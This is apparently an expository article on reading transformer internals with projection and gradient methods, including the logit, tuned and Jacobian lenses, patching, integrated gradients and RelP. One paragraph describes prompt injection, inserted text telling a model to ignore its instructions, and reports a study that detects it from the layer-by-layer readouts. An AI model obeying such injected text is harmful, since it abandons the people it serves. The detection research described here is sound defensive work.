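# Gradient-based and projection-based methods for reading the internal representations of transformers

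## What a transformer's internal state is, and two ways to read it

Gradient-based and projection-based methods turn a language model's internal states into words. The model picks its next word by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and people can't interpret these numbers directly. A projection method takes the list at an intermediate layer and scores it against the model's vocabulary, using the same final step that normally produces the output. A gradient method calculates how the output would change if the intermediate numbers changed slightly. Both produce a readout, which is a ranked list of vocabulary items. Researchers use readouts to study how a model arrives at an answer and to look for reasoning that doesn't appear in its text.

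### From tokens to logits

Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for building them. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

The model starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the model (hundreds of numbers in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one). This vector, the token's embedding, is the first value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. No layer replaces the vector outright, so at any depth

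state = embedding + everything the layers so far have added.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers exchange information only through it. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

A standard layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the tokens up to the current one, then copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions into the current position's stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and compresses the result back to the original length. *Understanding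 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits attention mainly with routing information, and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to produce "8" from the state at the last token, "is", whose own embedding holds no information about legs or webs. Attention must bring that information in from earlier positions, and the model presumably works out that the animal is a spider before it answers. "Spider" is an intermediate concept because it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and a useful readout should show it.

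After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size (the final normalization) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Every intermediate state has the same length as the final one, so the unembedding can convert any of them into a logit for every token. But nothing in the architecture forces a middle layer to represent "spider" in the form that the unembedding maps to the word "spider". Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free to carry information between layers in any form that later layers can use.

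### Directions, derivatives and the Jacobian

A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and any fixed pattern of a thousand numbers defines a direction in that space. Much interpretability research assumes that models represent concepts as such directions. On this view, the state's projection onto the "spider" direction measures how strongly the state represents "spider", and adding more of that direction shifts the model's behaviour toward spiders. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this hypothesis, that models represent all concepts as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts this way. They cite substantial evidence against the strong version.

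Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little point in asking what a single entry of the vector means, and one has to look for meaningful directions instead. The unembedding matrix already provides a set of them, since each of its rows is a direction that belongs to one token. Other methods assign different directions to the tokens.

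A derivative measures how much an output changes per unit of change in an input, as long as the change is small. For a system with several inputs and outputs, the Jacobian is the matrix of all these derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the state consists of two numbers: *s*, the amount of "spider", and *e*, the amount of "8". The unembedding passes them straight through as the logits of those two tokens. One layer remains before the output. It leaves *s* alone and adds to *e* an amount that depends on *s*, namely 6 × *s* while *s* lies between 0 and 1, and a flat 6 once *s* has passed 1. Start from *s* = 0.5 and *e* = 1. The final logits are 0.5 for "spider" and 1 + 3 = 4 for "8", and the Jacobian at this state is:

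| | per unit of *s* | per unit of *e* |
|---|---|---|
| logit of "spider" | 1 | 0 |
| logit of "8" | 6 | 1 |

Raising *s* by 0.1 increases the logit of "8" by 0.6. The 1s on the diagonal come from the residual stream, which carries each number forward whether or not the layer uses it.

The Jacobian depends on the point at which it is evaluated. At *s* = 3, increasing *s* slightly no longer changes the layer's output, so the 6 in the table becomes a 0, even though the layer itself is the same. In a real model, the matrix has thousands of rows and columns. Each prompt also has many such matrices, because attention lets the state at one position influence the final state at every later position.

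### Three questions about one state

Suppose the model's state partway through the spider prompt is *s* = 3 and *e* = 1. To see which words this state resembles, a researcher can apply the unembedding to it directly. This gives "spider" a logit of 3 and "8" a logit of 1, so "spider" ranks first, even though the model will go on to answer "8" (with a logit of 7, against 3 for "spider"). The best-known method of this kind is the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding unchanged to an intermediate state. The calculation does not use the later layers.

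We can also measure how the output would change if the state changed. Here, the derivative of the logit for "8" with respect to *s* is 0. A researcher relying on this number alone would conclude that the answer has nothing to do with spiders.

To test what the model uses, we can set *s* to 0 and run the remaining layer. The logit of "8" falls from 7 to 1, so the answer depended heavily on "spider". The projection identified the right concept but gave no evidence that it affected the answer, and the gradient did not show the dependence because the layer had saturated.

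In other arrangements, a gradient method should do better than projection. Suppose the middle layers store the animal in a third number, *u*, which the unembedding gives no weight to, and a later layer adds *u* into *s*. A projection of the earlier state doesn't show "spider", but the Jacobian has a 1 in the row for "spider" and the column for *u*. The architecture leads us to expect this arrangement in early and middle layers.

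Or suppose the state still carries some "web" left over from the prompt, in a number that no later layer uses. The projection lists "web". The gradient of the "8" logit with respect to that number is 0, which is correct this time, since deleting the number leaves the "8" logit unchanged. But the gradient of the "web" logit is 1, because the residual stream carries the number directly to the output. The result of a gradient method therefore depends on which output it differentiates. A method for finding what drives the answer "8" and a method for finding which words a state promotes can disagree about the same state without either being wrong. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is for finding which words a state promotes in general. It averages Jacobians over many texts and does not use the Jacobian for the current prompt.

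Papers classify gradient methods differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) counts gradients as observation-based techniques, since the researcher changes nothing in the model. Gurnee and colleagues describe their Jacobian as a "first-order causal effect". Both descriptions are defensible. The derivative is computed without intervening, but it describes the later computation and predicts the effect of a small enough intervention. Removing a concept is a larger change, so the prediction may fail, as it did in the toy example.

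### Ablation and activation patching

Interventions on a model's internals come in two main forms. Ablation removes something from a state during a run. The researcher may overwrite a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most internal values. It is also possible to remove one direction and keep the rest. For a state *h* and a direction *w*, the new state is

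*h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*,

where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and summing. After this step the state has no component left along *w*.

Ablating a whole state is a blunt test. The state at "is" also reflects that the text is English, that the question concerns legs and that the answer should be a number, and wiping it out damages all of these together. Activation patching gets around this by replacing the state with one from a carefully chosen second run. For the spider prompt, a suitable partner would be "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", where the answer is "6". The procedure goes as follows:

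1. Run the honey prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run the spider prompt, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the state with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and record how far the logits have shifted from "8" toward "6".
4. Repeat for the other layers and positions of interest.

The two prompts differ only in the animal, so a shift toward "6" means the overwritten state carried information about the animal that later layers used. Gurnee and colleagues made a narrower change on the spider prompt. They swapped only the state's "spider" component for "ant", and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

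The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that inserting a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the state is necessary to maintain it. If an answer requires two components together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but breaking either one spoils it. If either component can produce the answer alone, breaking one changes nothing, and a researcher who only broke them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Real models contain such redundancy, including backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after removing information does not show that the model didn't use it.

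A patch can reproduce an output through components that are dormant in the ordinary run, so a successful intervention need not recover the model's natural computation, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) add that patching one site at a time generally cannot detect whether an attention head's contribution depends on earlier heads. For example, if patching one head moves the gap between two logits by 0.5, that head might still contribute a different amount once an earlier head has changed.

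Researchers judge both kinds of reading by intervention. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which evidence of association cannot by itself support a claim about the effects of a change. A readable pattern in a state may predict the output perfectly because something in an earlier layer produces both. To test whether the model uses the pattern, researchers have to change the state and see what happens to the output. Even then, the evidence covers only the conditions tested. It can show that changing the state changes the answer on those prompts, but this is not enough to establish the mechanism that produces the answer.

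### Faithfulness, plausibility and decodability

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes with. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

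Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can establish only that an explanation is plausible, because a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. For a similar reason, they object to scoring faithfulness against answers that people supply, which reflect what a model *should* do. For the spider prompt, a readout with "spider" at the top looks right because a person would get to "8" that way. But the model might have learned to associate "legs" and "webs" directly with "8", with "spider" as a by-product.

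Decodability is a weaker property than faithfulness. Information is decodable from a state if some procedure, such as a classifier trained on many labeled states, can recover it. Barez and colleagues note that such information may be a leftover that later layers never access, and that a powerful enough classifier may itself construct the property from other information in the state. Reading "spider" from a state therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

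Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies, so they ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Among other measures, Barez and colleagues propose the correlation, across many inputs, between the importance a method assigns to a component and the effect of intervening on it. Researchers have not agreed on a single test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, observes that they rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

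The central question about the two families of methods is whether gradients reveal causal structure that projections miss. There is good reason to expect this, because gradients take account of the later layers and projections leave them out. But a gradient captures only how those layers respond to small changes, and a gradient averaged over many texts may not hold for a particular prompt. To show that gradients reveal more causal structure, their readings would have to predict the effects of interventions better than projections do. More sensible-looking word lists would not be enough, because they could be more plausible without being more accurate.

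## Reading a layer by projecting it onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to turn an intermediate state into words is to pretend that the model stops there. For the residual-stream vector *h* at one layer and one token position, the logit lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(*h*)).

Here norm is the final normalization and W_U is the unembedding. Researchers usually repeat the projection at every layer and position and lay out the top tokens in a grid, with the text along one axis and the layers along the other. They don't have to train anything, because the model already contains both operations.

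The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, though a commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had presented essentially the same technique a few months before. The post applied the method to GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers and states of 1,600 numbers, and used the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3, as the test passage. Very early layers tended to give nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right grammatical type or register, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction was often among the top candidates. The readouts converge on that prediction whether or not it is correct. After "an aut", one intermediate layer's top candidate was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an intermediate layer gave "million" and the final prediction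 was a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion".

One of nostalgebraist's other examples is harder to interpret. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readouts until the last few layers. Either attention had not yet copied the word to that position, or it had copied it in a form that the unembedding does not map to a high score for "plasma". The logit lens cannot distinguish these cases, so a word's low rank in a readout is weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

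### The assumption of shared coordinates

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, wrote out what the logit lens leaves out. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the model's true logits are

W_U norm(*h* + everything the later layers add),

and the logit lens sets the second term to zero. The result is easy to interpret if the later layers only refine a guess that is already there. This requires the intermediate layers to use the final layer's coordinates, meaning that they represent "spider" along the same direction that the unembedding associates with the word "spider".

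The architecture doesn't guarantee that intermediate readouts will be meaningful. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer first rotate the vector in some arbitrary way, which would make its intermediate readouts meaningless.

Two features of ordinary transformers discourage a layer from switching coordinates. The first is the residual connection, through which each layer only adds to the old vector. To switch coordinates, a layer would have to cancel the old version as well as write the new one. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a change of size 1 needs a weight of size 1. Making the change in one layer gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while making a tenth of it in each of ten layers gives a penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The penalty is therefore smaller for many small steps than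 for a few large ones, and nostalgebraist suggested that this is why GPT-2's readouts change smoothly.

Recent evidence suggests that coordinates are fairly stable across layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. Their tests included moving these vectors to other layers, and they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This doesn't fully justify the logit lens, because coordinates could stay the same through most of a model and still differ from those of the unembedding. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to match the unembedding's coordinates. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret the neurons' outputs.

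The logit lens fails badly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-3, it gave no interpretable predictions for their sample passage before layer 21. They used a modified version that keeps the model's last layer, which nostalgebraist had devised because the plain version did so poorly on the GPT-Neo family. On BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, the top token was often the *input* token in more than half of the layers. The OPT result may not hold for larger versions, though later papers sometimes describe it simply as a failure on "OPT".

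Even when logit lens readouts look sensible, they can be biased toward certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text, then doing the same for the model's final output. An unbiased lens would produce the same averages as the model. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. A token near the top of a logit lens readout may be there because the lens gives it a high probability on every text, so it is worth checking a few unrelated prompts before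 interpreting it.

Part of the trouble is that a few entries in the vector vary far more than the rest, but only at some depths. In Pythia 12B, two entries begin to do this at layer 4. Even after removing these two entries, Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of variation in the states drifted steadily from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end. The logit lens applies a normalization and a matrix suited to the final layer's pattern, so it is least reliable at the layers whose pattern differs most from that one.

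### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer. The later layers' contributions are not zero on average, so the lens adds a constant vector *b* to stand in for them. A square matrix *A* then handles the change of coordinates. The tuned lens is

softmax(W_U norm(*A**h* + *b*)),

with a separate *A* and *b* for every layer. The combination of a matrix and a constant is an affine map.

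To fit the map, one runs text through the model and trains *A* and *b* while keeping the model's own weights fixed. Training minimizes the KL divergence at each position between the distribution the lens produces from the intermediate state and the model's final distribution. Each *A* starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and fitted all of a model's layers in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

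The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the next word in the text, so its training does not reward it for computing things that the model did not. It can still learn to use anything in the state that helps predict the model's output, and Gurnee and colleagues object that on multi-step prompts it tends to skip ahead to the final answer.

The tuned lens was clearly better than the logit lens at predicting the model's output. Belrose and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters and scored the lenses by perplexity (a perplexity of 20 means that the lens is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens). The tuned lens consistently had lower perplexity, including on BLOOM, and was much less biased toward particular tokens. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as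 a lens fitted directly to Vicuna.

The lens could predict the model's output well without relying on the same information as the model, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In the first, they found the direction in a layer's state whose ablation changed the lens's output most, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They ablated each direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. They then ablated the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that strongly affected the lens also changed the model's output.

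In the second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens's output changes in the same way as the model's. They replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with values from another text, then compared the resulting shifts in the two distributions. On Pythia 160M, the shifts were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

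These results are evidence against the worry that the tuned lens reads something irrelevant, but they are less informative about individual readouts. A lens trained to reproduce a model's predictions will naturally depend on directions that affect those predictions, and both tests average over many texts. Neither test checks whether the model used a particular word from the top of a readout, such as "spider", on that prompt.

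Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens could detect prompt injection, an attack in which text inserted into a prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions. On nine multiple-choice tasks, they recorded how the probabilities of the answer options changed across the layers of Pythia 12B and passed these records to standard outlier detectors. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. But a simpler detector, which only measured how unusual the middle layer's state was without converting it to words, did about as well overall, though the tuned lens beat it on one task.

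Researchers still use the tuned lens in 2026, sometimes for purposes far from its original one. In the Apple study *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about images. They asked questions like "is there a blue sphere?" and followed the tuned lens scores of two tokens, "Yes" and "No", through the layers. From those scores alone, small classifiers could recover much of what the full residual stream contained, including properties of the sphere that the question had not mentioned. Evidently, a projection trained to predict the answer still preserves much information that has no bearing on it.

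### Splitting the final logit among components

The logit lens reads the total that has accumulated in the residual stream by some layer. Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to what a single component added. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, set out the derivation. The last state is the embedding plus all the attention and MLP outputs, and a token's logit is the dot product of that state with the token's row *u* of the unembedding. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

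logit = *u*·embedding + the sum of *u*·(attention output) + the sum of *u*·(MLP output),

with one term for each layer's attention and one for each layer's MLP. Each attention output is itself a sum over heads, so every head gets its own term.

It is usually more useful to explain the gap between two tokens than a single logit. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a component that raises all city names equally does nothing to choose between them. For a gap, one replaces *u* with the difference between the two tokens' rows. Take a prompt that asks for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model has only three contributions to "Paris minus Rome":

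| Component | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 |
| One attention head | 1.5 |
| One MLP | 2.3 |
| Total | 4.0 |

A gap of 4.0 makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome", since *e*⁴ ≈ 55. If the components act in the order the table lists them, a logit lens with the same normalization would show the gap growing from 0.2 to 1.7 to 4.0.

The final normalization complicates this because it divides the state by a measure of its overall size, which depends on all the components together. To keep the sum exact, researchers record the divisor from the run and hold it fixed. For example, if the raw contributions were 0.4, 3.0 and 4.6 and the divisor was 2, deleting the MLP might shrink the state so that the divisor fell to 1.6. The remaining gap would then be 3.4 / 1.6, or about 2.1, rather than the 1.7 in the table. So even when nothing else lies between a component and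 the output, its attribution is not quite the effect of removing it.

Ferrando and colleagues extended the split to the words of the prompt. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so each position contributes a share. But by the middle of a model, the state at a position is a mixture of several words, so their method estimates the mixture and divides that position's share among the words in proportion. If two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and a word makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, the word receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

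They tested this on grammatical choices such as "has" against "have", where the deciding word is the subject of the sentence. On GPT-2 Small, their attributions ranked the deciding word higher than did two simple gradient methods or a method that deletes words from the prompt and measures the change. Linguistic rules determined which word should decide the grammar, so the result is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

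Recent work often pairs the method with an intervention. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a transformer that places digits in a Sudoku-style grid. The projection suggested that one attention head lowers a digit's logit in every cell of a column that already contains that digit, and slightly raises it in the neighbouring columns. The study also ablated the head, replacing its output with its average, to measure how much of the suppression depended on it. The result supported the projection, at 1.43 logits for the columns the head serves and −0.17 for the control.

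### Indirect effects and erased outputs

A component can affect the answer directly, when the unembedding reads its output, or indirectly, when later components use that output. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect. Suppose an early head in the Eiffel Tower example copies "Eiffel" to the last position, where the MLP uses it to retrieve "Paris". The head's output may be orthogonal to the "Paris minus Rome" direction. Its attribution would then be 0 and the MLP's 2.3, even though deleting the head would eliminate the MLP's contribution. Every number in the table would correctly measure a direct effect, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that the head is irrelevant.

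The opposite error can also occur, when a component receives a large attribution for output that never reaches the end of the model. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with 512-number states, and described it in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023). The case involves one attention head in the first layer, L0H2.

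To follow a head's output *b* through the model, they calculated how much of it remained in a later state *a*, using the ratio *a*·*b* / *b*·*b*. A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it is left. For L0H2, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of the output.

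Janiak and colleagues then tested whether these six heads were responding to L0H2's output or whether their own outputs merely happened to point in the opposite direction. They subtracted L0H2's output from the heads' input but left it in the residual stream. The ratio now stayed at 0.91 after the third layer, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading L0H2's output.

As a result, L0H2 and the erasing heads receive large attribution scores of opposite sign. Across 30 text samples, their contributions to the gap between the model's top two predictions had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

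For the adversarial example, they picked four tokens that L0H2's output favours and wrote prompts that those tokens would naturally complete. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Direct logit attribution attributes a substantial share of that difference to L0H2. They then replaced L0H2's input with internal states from 300 samples of unrelated text and measured its contribution to the same logit difference. If L0H2 had been using the cupboard sentence, its contribution should have disappeared, but it stayed the same, as did its contributions on the other three prompts. The contributions of the other heads with the highest attributions changed drastically under the same test.

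Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. The swap alone shows only that the head pushes toward "bottom" whatever the text is about, and a constant push could still affect the answer. The erasure makes the net effect small, but it cancels only 61% of the push on average in terms of logits, so some of the effect may survive. Even so, an analyst who saw only the attribution would have mistaken L0H2 for a head that identifies where objects are in a cupboard. The evidence comes from one head in one small model, and the researchers say further work must establish how common this is. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions average out, and adding activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

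Erasure affects the logit lens too. A readout taken after the second layer of GELU-4L would be tilted toward "bottom" because it includes all of L0H2's output, which the third layer then erases. A gradient should do better here. The erasing heads write roughly the negative of what they read, so a small change to L0H2's output also changes theirs in the opposite direction, and a derivative taken through the third layer would include both changes. Janiak and colleagues did not test gradients, but their account of the mechanism predicts this fairly directly.

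### When a projection is enough

Most of these problems shrink toward the end of the model, because fewer layers remain to rotate, erase or act on the state. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output. The Jacobian lens gives the same readout there, because the Jacobian of the final state with respect to itself is the identity matrix. If a model settles on its answer late, a more elaborate method adds little to finding out when.

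A small replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, illustrates this. The plain logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested, and ranked it first by the last of those layers. The replication used at most 150 sequences to fit the Jacobian lens, against about 1,000 in Anthropic's study. It also used GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist first got the logit lens to work, and projection has a natural advantage in finding the model's eventual answer. Even with these limitations, the result shows that the logit lens can do better while using less compute.

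The logit lens is also quick. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening unit of a university course on interpretability, teaches it among the first techniques, and researchers use it in roughly the same way, as a first look that suggests what to test. It now runs on large models without much difficulty. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, saved the states at every layer while Llama 3.1 70B generated text, and converted them to tokens afterwards. The model generated about 21 tokens a second on four GPUs while saving the states. By their estimate, the states for 1,500 tokens take up about 2 gigabytes. Their experiments measured speed, not the quality of the early layers' readouts on these models.

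By late 2026 there were enough lenses for *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) to arrange them in a family tree. The logit lens can be used on a new model straight away, but the others must first be fitted to each model. A tuned lens needs a short training run. A Jacobian lens needs one backward pass through the model for every number in the state, repeated for each text in the sample. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared decoders for finding hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models and found that the Jacobian lens did not always help where the logit lens already ranked the target word first.

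## Measuring influence on a single prompt with gradients

Gradient methods take into account the later layers, which a logit lens readout leaves out. On a single prompt, researchers mostly use gradients to score how much a particular attention head or MLP affected one chosen output. This output, written *M*, could be the logit of "8" in the spider prompt, or the gap between the logits of "8" and "6".

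### Gradient times activation and attribution patching

Let *a* be a component's activation, meaning the vector it produces on the current prompt. After an ordinary run, a backward pass works from *M* back through the layers and computes the gradient ∇*M*(*a*), the derivative of *M* with respect to each entry of *a*. One backward pass does this for every component at once. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, and *M* may be very sensitive to a component that is barely active. Gradient times activation takes both into account:

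*a* · ∇*M*(*a*).

If *M* responded to *a* in a straight line, this would be exactly how far *M* falls when a researcher sets *a* to zero.

Zero is often an unnatural value for an activation. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast approximation to activation patching, uses the activation *a*′ from a second prompt instead:

(*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*M*(*a*).

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes supply *a* and *a*′ for every component, and the backward pass supplies the gradients. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, so testing 1,000 attention heads takes 1,000 patched runs for each pair of prompts.

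This shortcut can give wrong estimates, as the toy model from the first section shows. Its last layer adds 6 × *s* to the logit of "8" until *s*, the amount of "spider", reaches 1, and adds 6 for any larger *s*. Suppose *s* is 0.9 on the spider prompt and 0.5 on the honey prompt. The estimated effect of patching the honey value into the spider run is −0.4 × 6 = −2.4, which is correct. Now suppose *s* is 3 on the spider prompt. The gradient there is 0, so the estimate is 0, but the patch lowers the logit by 3. If we instead patch the spider value into the honey run, the gradient is 6 and the estimate is 2.5 × 6 = 15, while the true change is 3. The estimate for the same two prompts can therefore be far too small or far too large, depending on which run supplies the gradient.

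### Integrated gradients and the redundancy problem

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a straight path. For a path from a baseline *a*₀ to the actual activation *a*, the attribution is

(*a* − *a*₀) · (average of ∇*M* at *a*₀ + *t*(*a* − *a*₀), for *t* from 0 to 1).

On the path from *s* = 0.5 to *s* = 3, the gradient is 6 for the first fifth and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1.2. Multiplying this by the change in *s* gives 2.5 × 1.2 = 3, the correct answer. The method works because adding up a derivative along a path gives the total change. When the path moves only one component, the gradient averaged over enough points, times the change in that component, must therefore equal the effect of patching it. Researchers usually evaluate the gradient at perhaps five or ten points, each with its own forward and backward pass.

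If several inputs move along the path together, their attributions add up to the total change in *M*, and the method also has to divide that change among them. Take an output that two inputs can each produce alone:

output = min(1, *a* + *b*), with *a* = *b* = 1.

When *a* and *b* are both 1, their sum is 2, so the output min(1, *a* + *b*) is capped at 1. A small change to either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 also leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients starts with both inputs at 0 and raises them together. The output rises until each input reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so each input has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second.

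| | *a* | *b* | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output after removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Patching either input alone has no effect here, so even an estimator that reproduced activation patching perfectly would give both a score of 0, as the gradient does. Only removing both together shows that the output depends on them. This differs from the saturated "spider" layer, where the gradient misestimated the effect of a single intervention and a real patch would have corrected the error.

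Integrated gradients gives a more sensible total, but the 0.5 it assigns to each input is not the effect of removing that input from the intact run. The split also depends on the path. It is even here because we raised both inputs at the same rate. If we raised *a* all the way to 1 before changing *b*, *a* would get the whole 1 and *b* would get nothing.

### Relevance propagation and RelP

Integrated gradients corrects for problems with the gradient by computing it many times, while layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from research on image classifiers, uses a single backward pass with modified rules. It treats the output score as "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer. At each layer, it divides each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs according to their contributions, using rules designed to keep the total the same at every layer.

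In a transformer, most of this amounts to ordinary backpropagation with certain quantities held constant at the values they had in the forward run:

| Part of the model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the divisor constant |
| Activation function in the MLP | Treat it as the input times a constant factor |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two signals, as in a gated MLP | Give each signal half of the relevance |
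| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient (in the simplest version) |

The rule for activation functions shows why this can help. SiLU, a common activation function, multiplies its input *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. At *x* = −1.28, the factor is about 0.22 and the output is about −0.28. The curve is at its lowest point here, so the derivative is 0 and gradient times activation gives the input a score of 0. Holding the factor constant gives a score of −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, which matches the change in output when the input goes from 0 to −1.28.

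Relevance patching (RelP) is attribution patching with the gradient replaced by the coefficient these rules produce. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on indirect object identification, a standard task in which a model must complete sentences like "Anna and Paul met at the park, and Paul handed a book to" with "Anna". They built 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped, patched the components one by one to measure their real effects, and calculated how well each method's scores correlated with those effects. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

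| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
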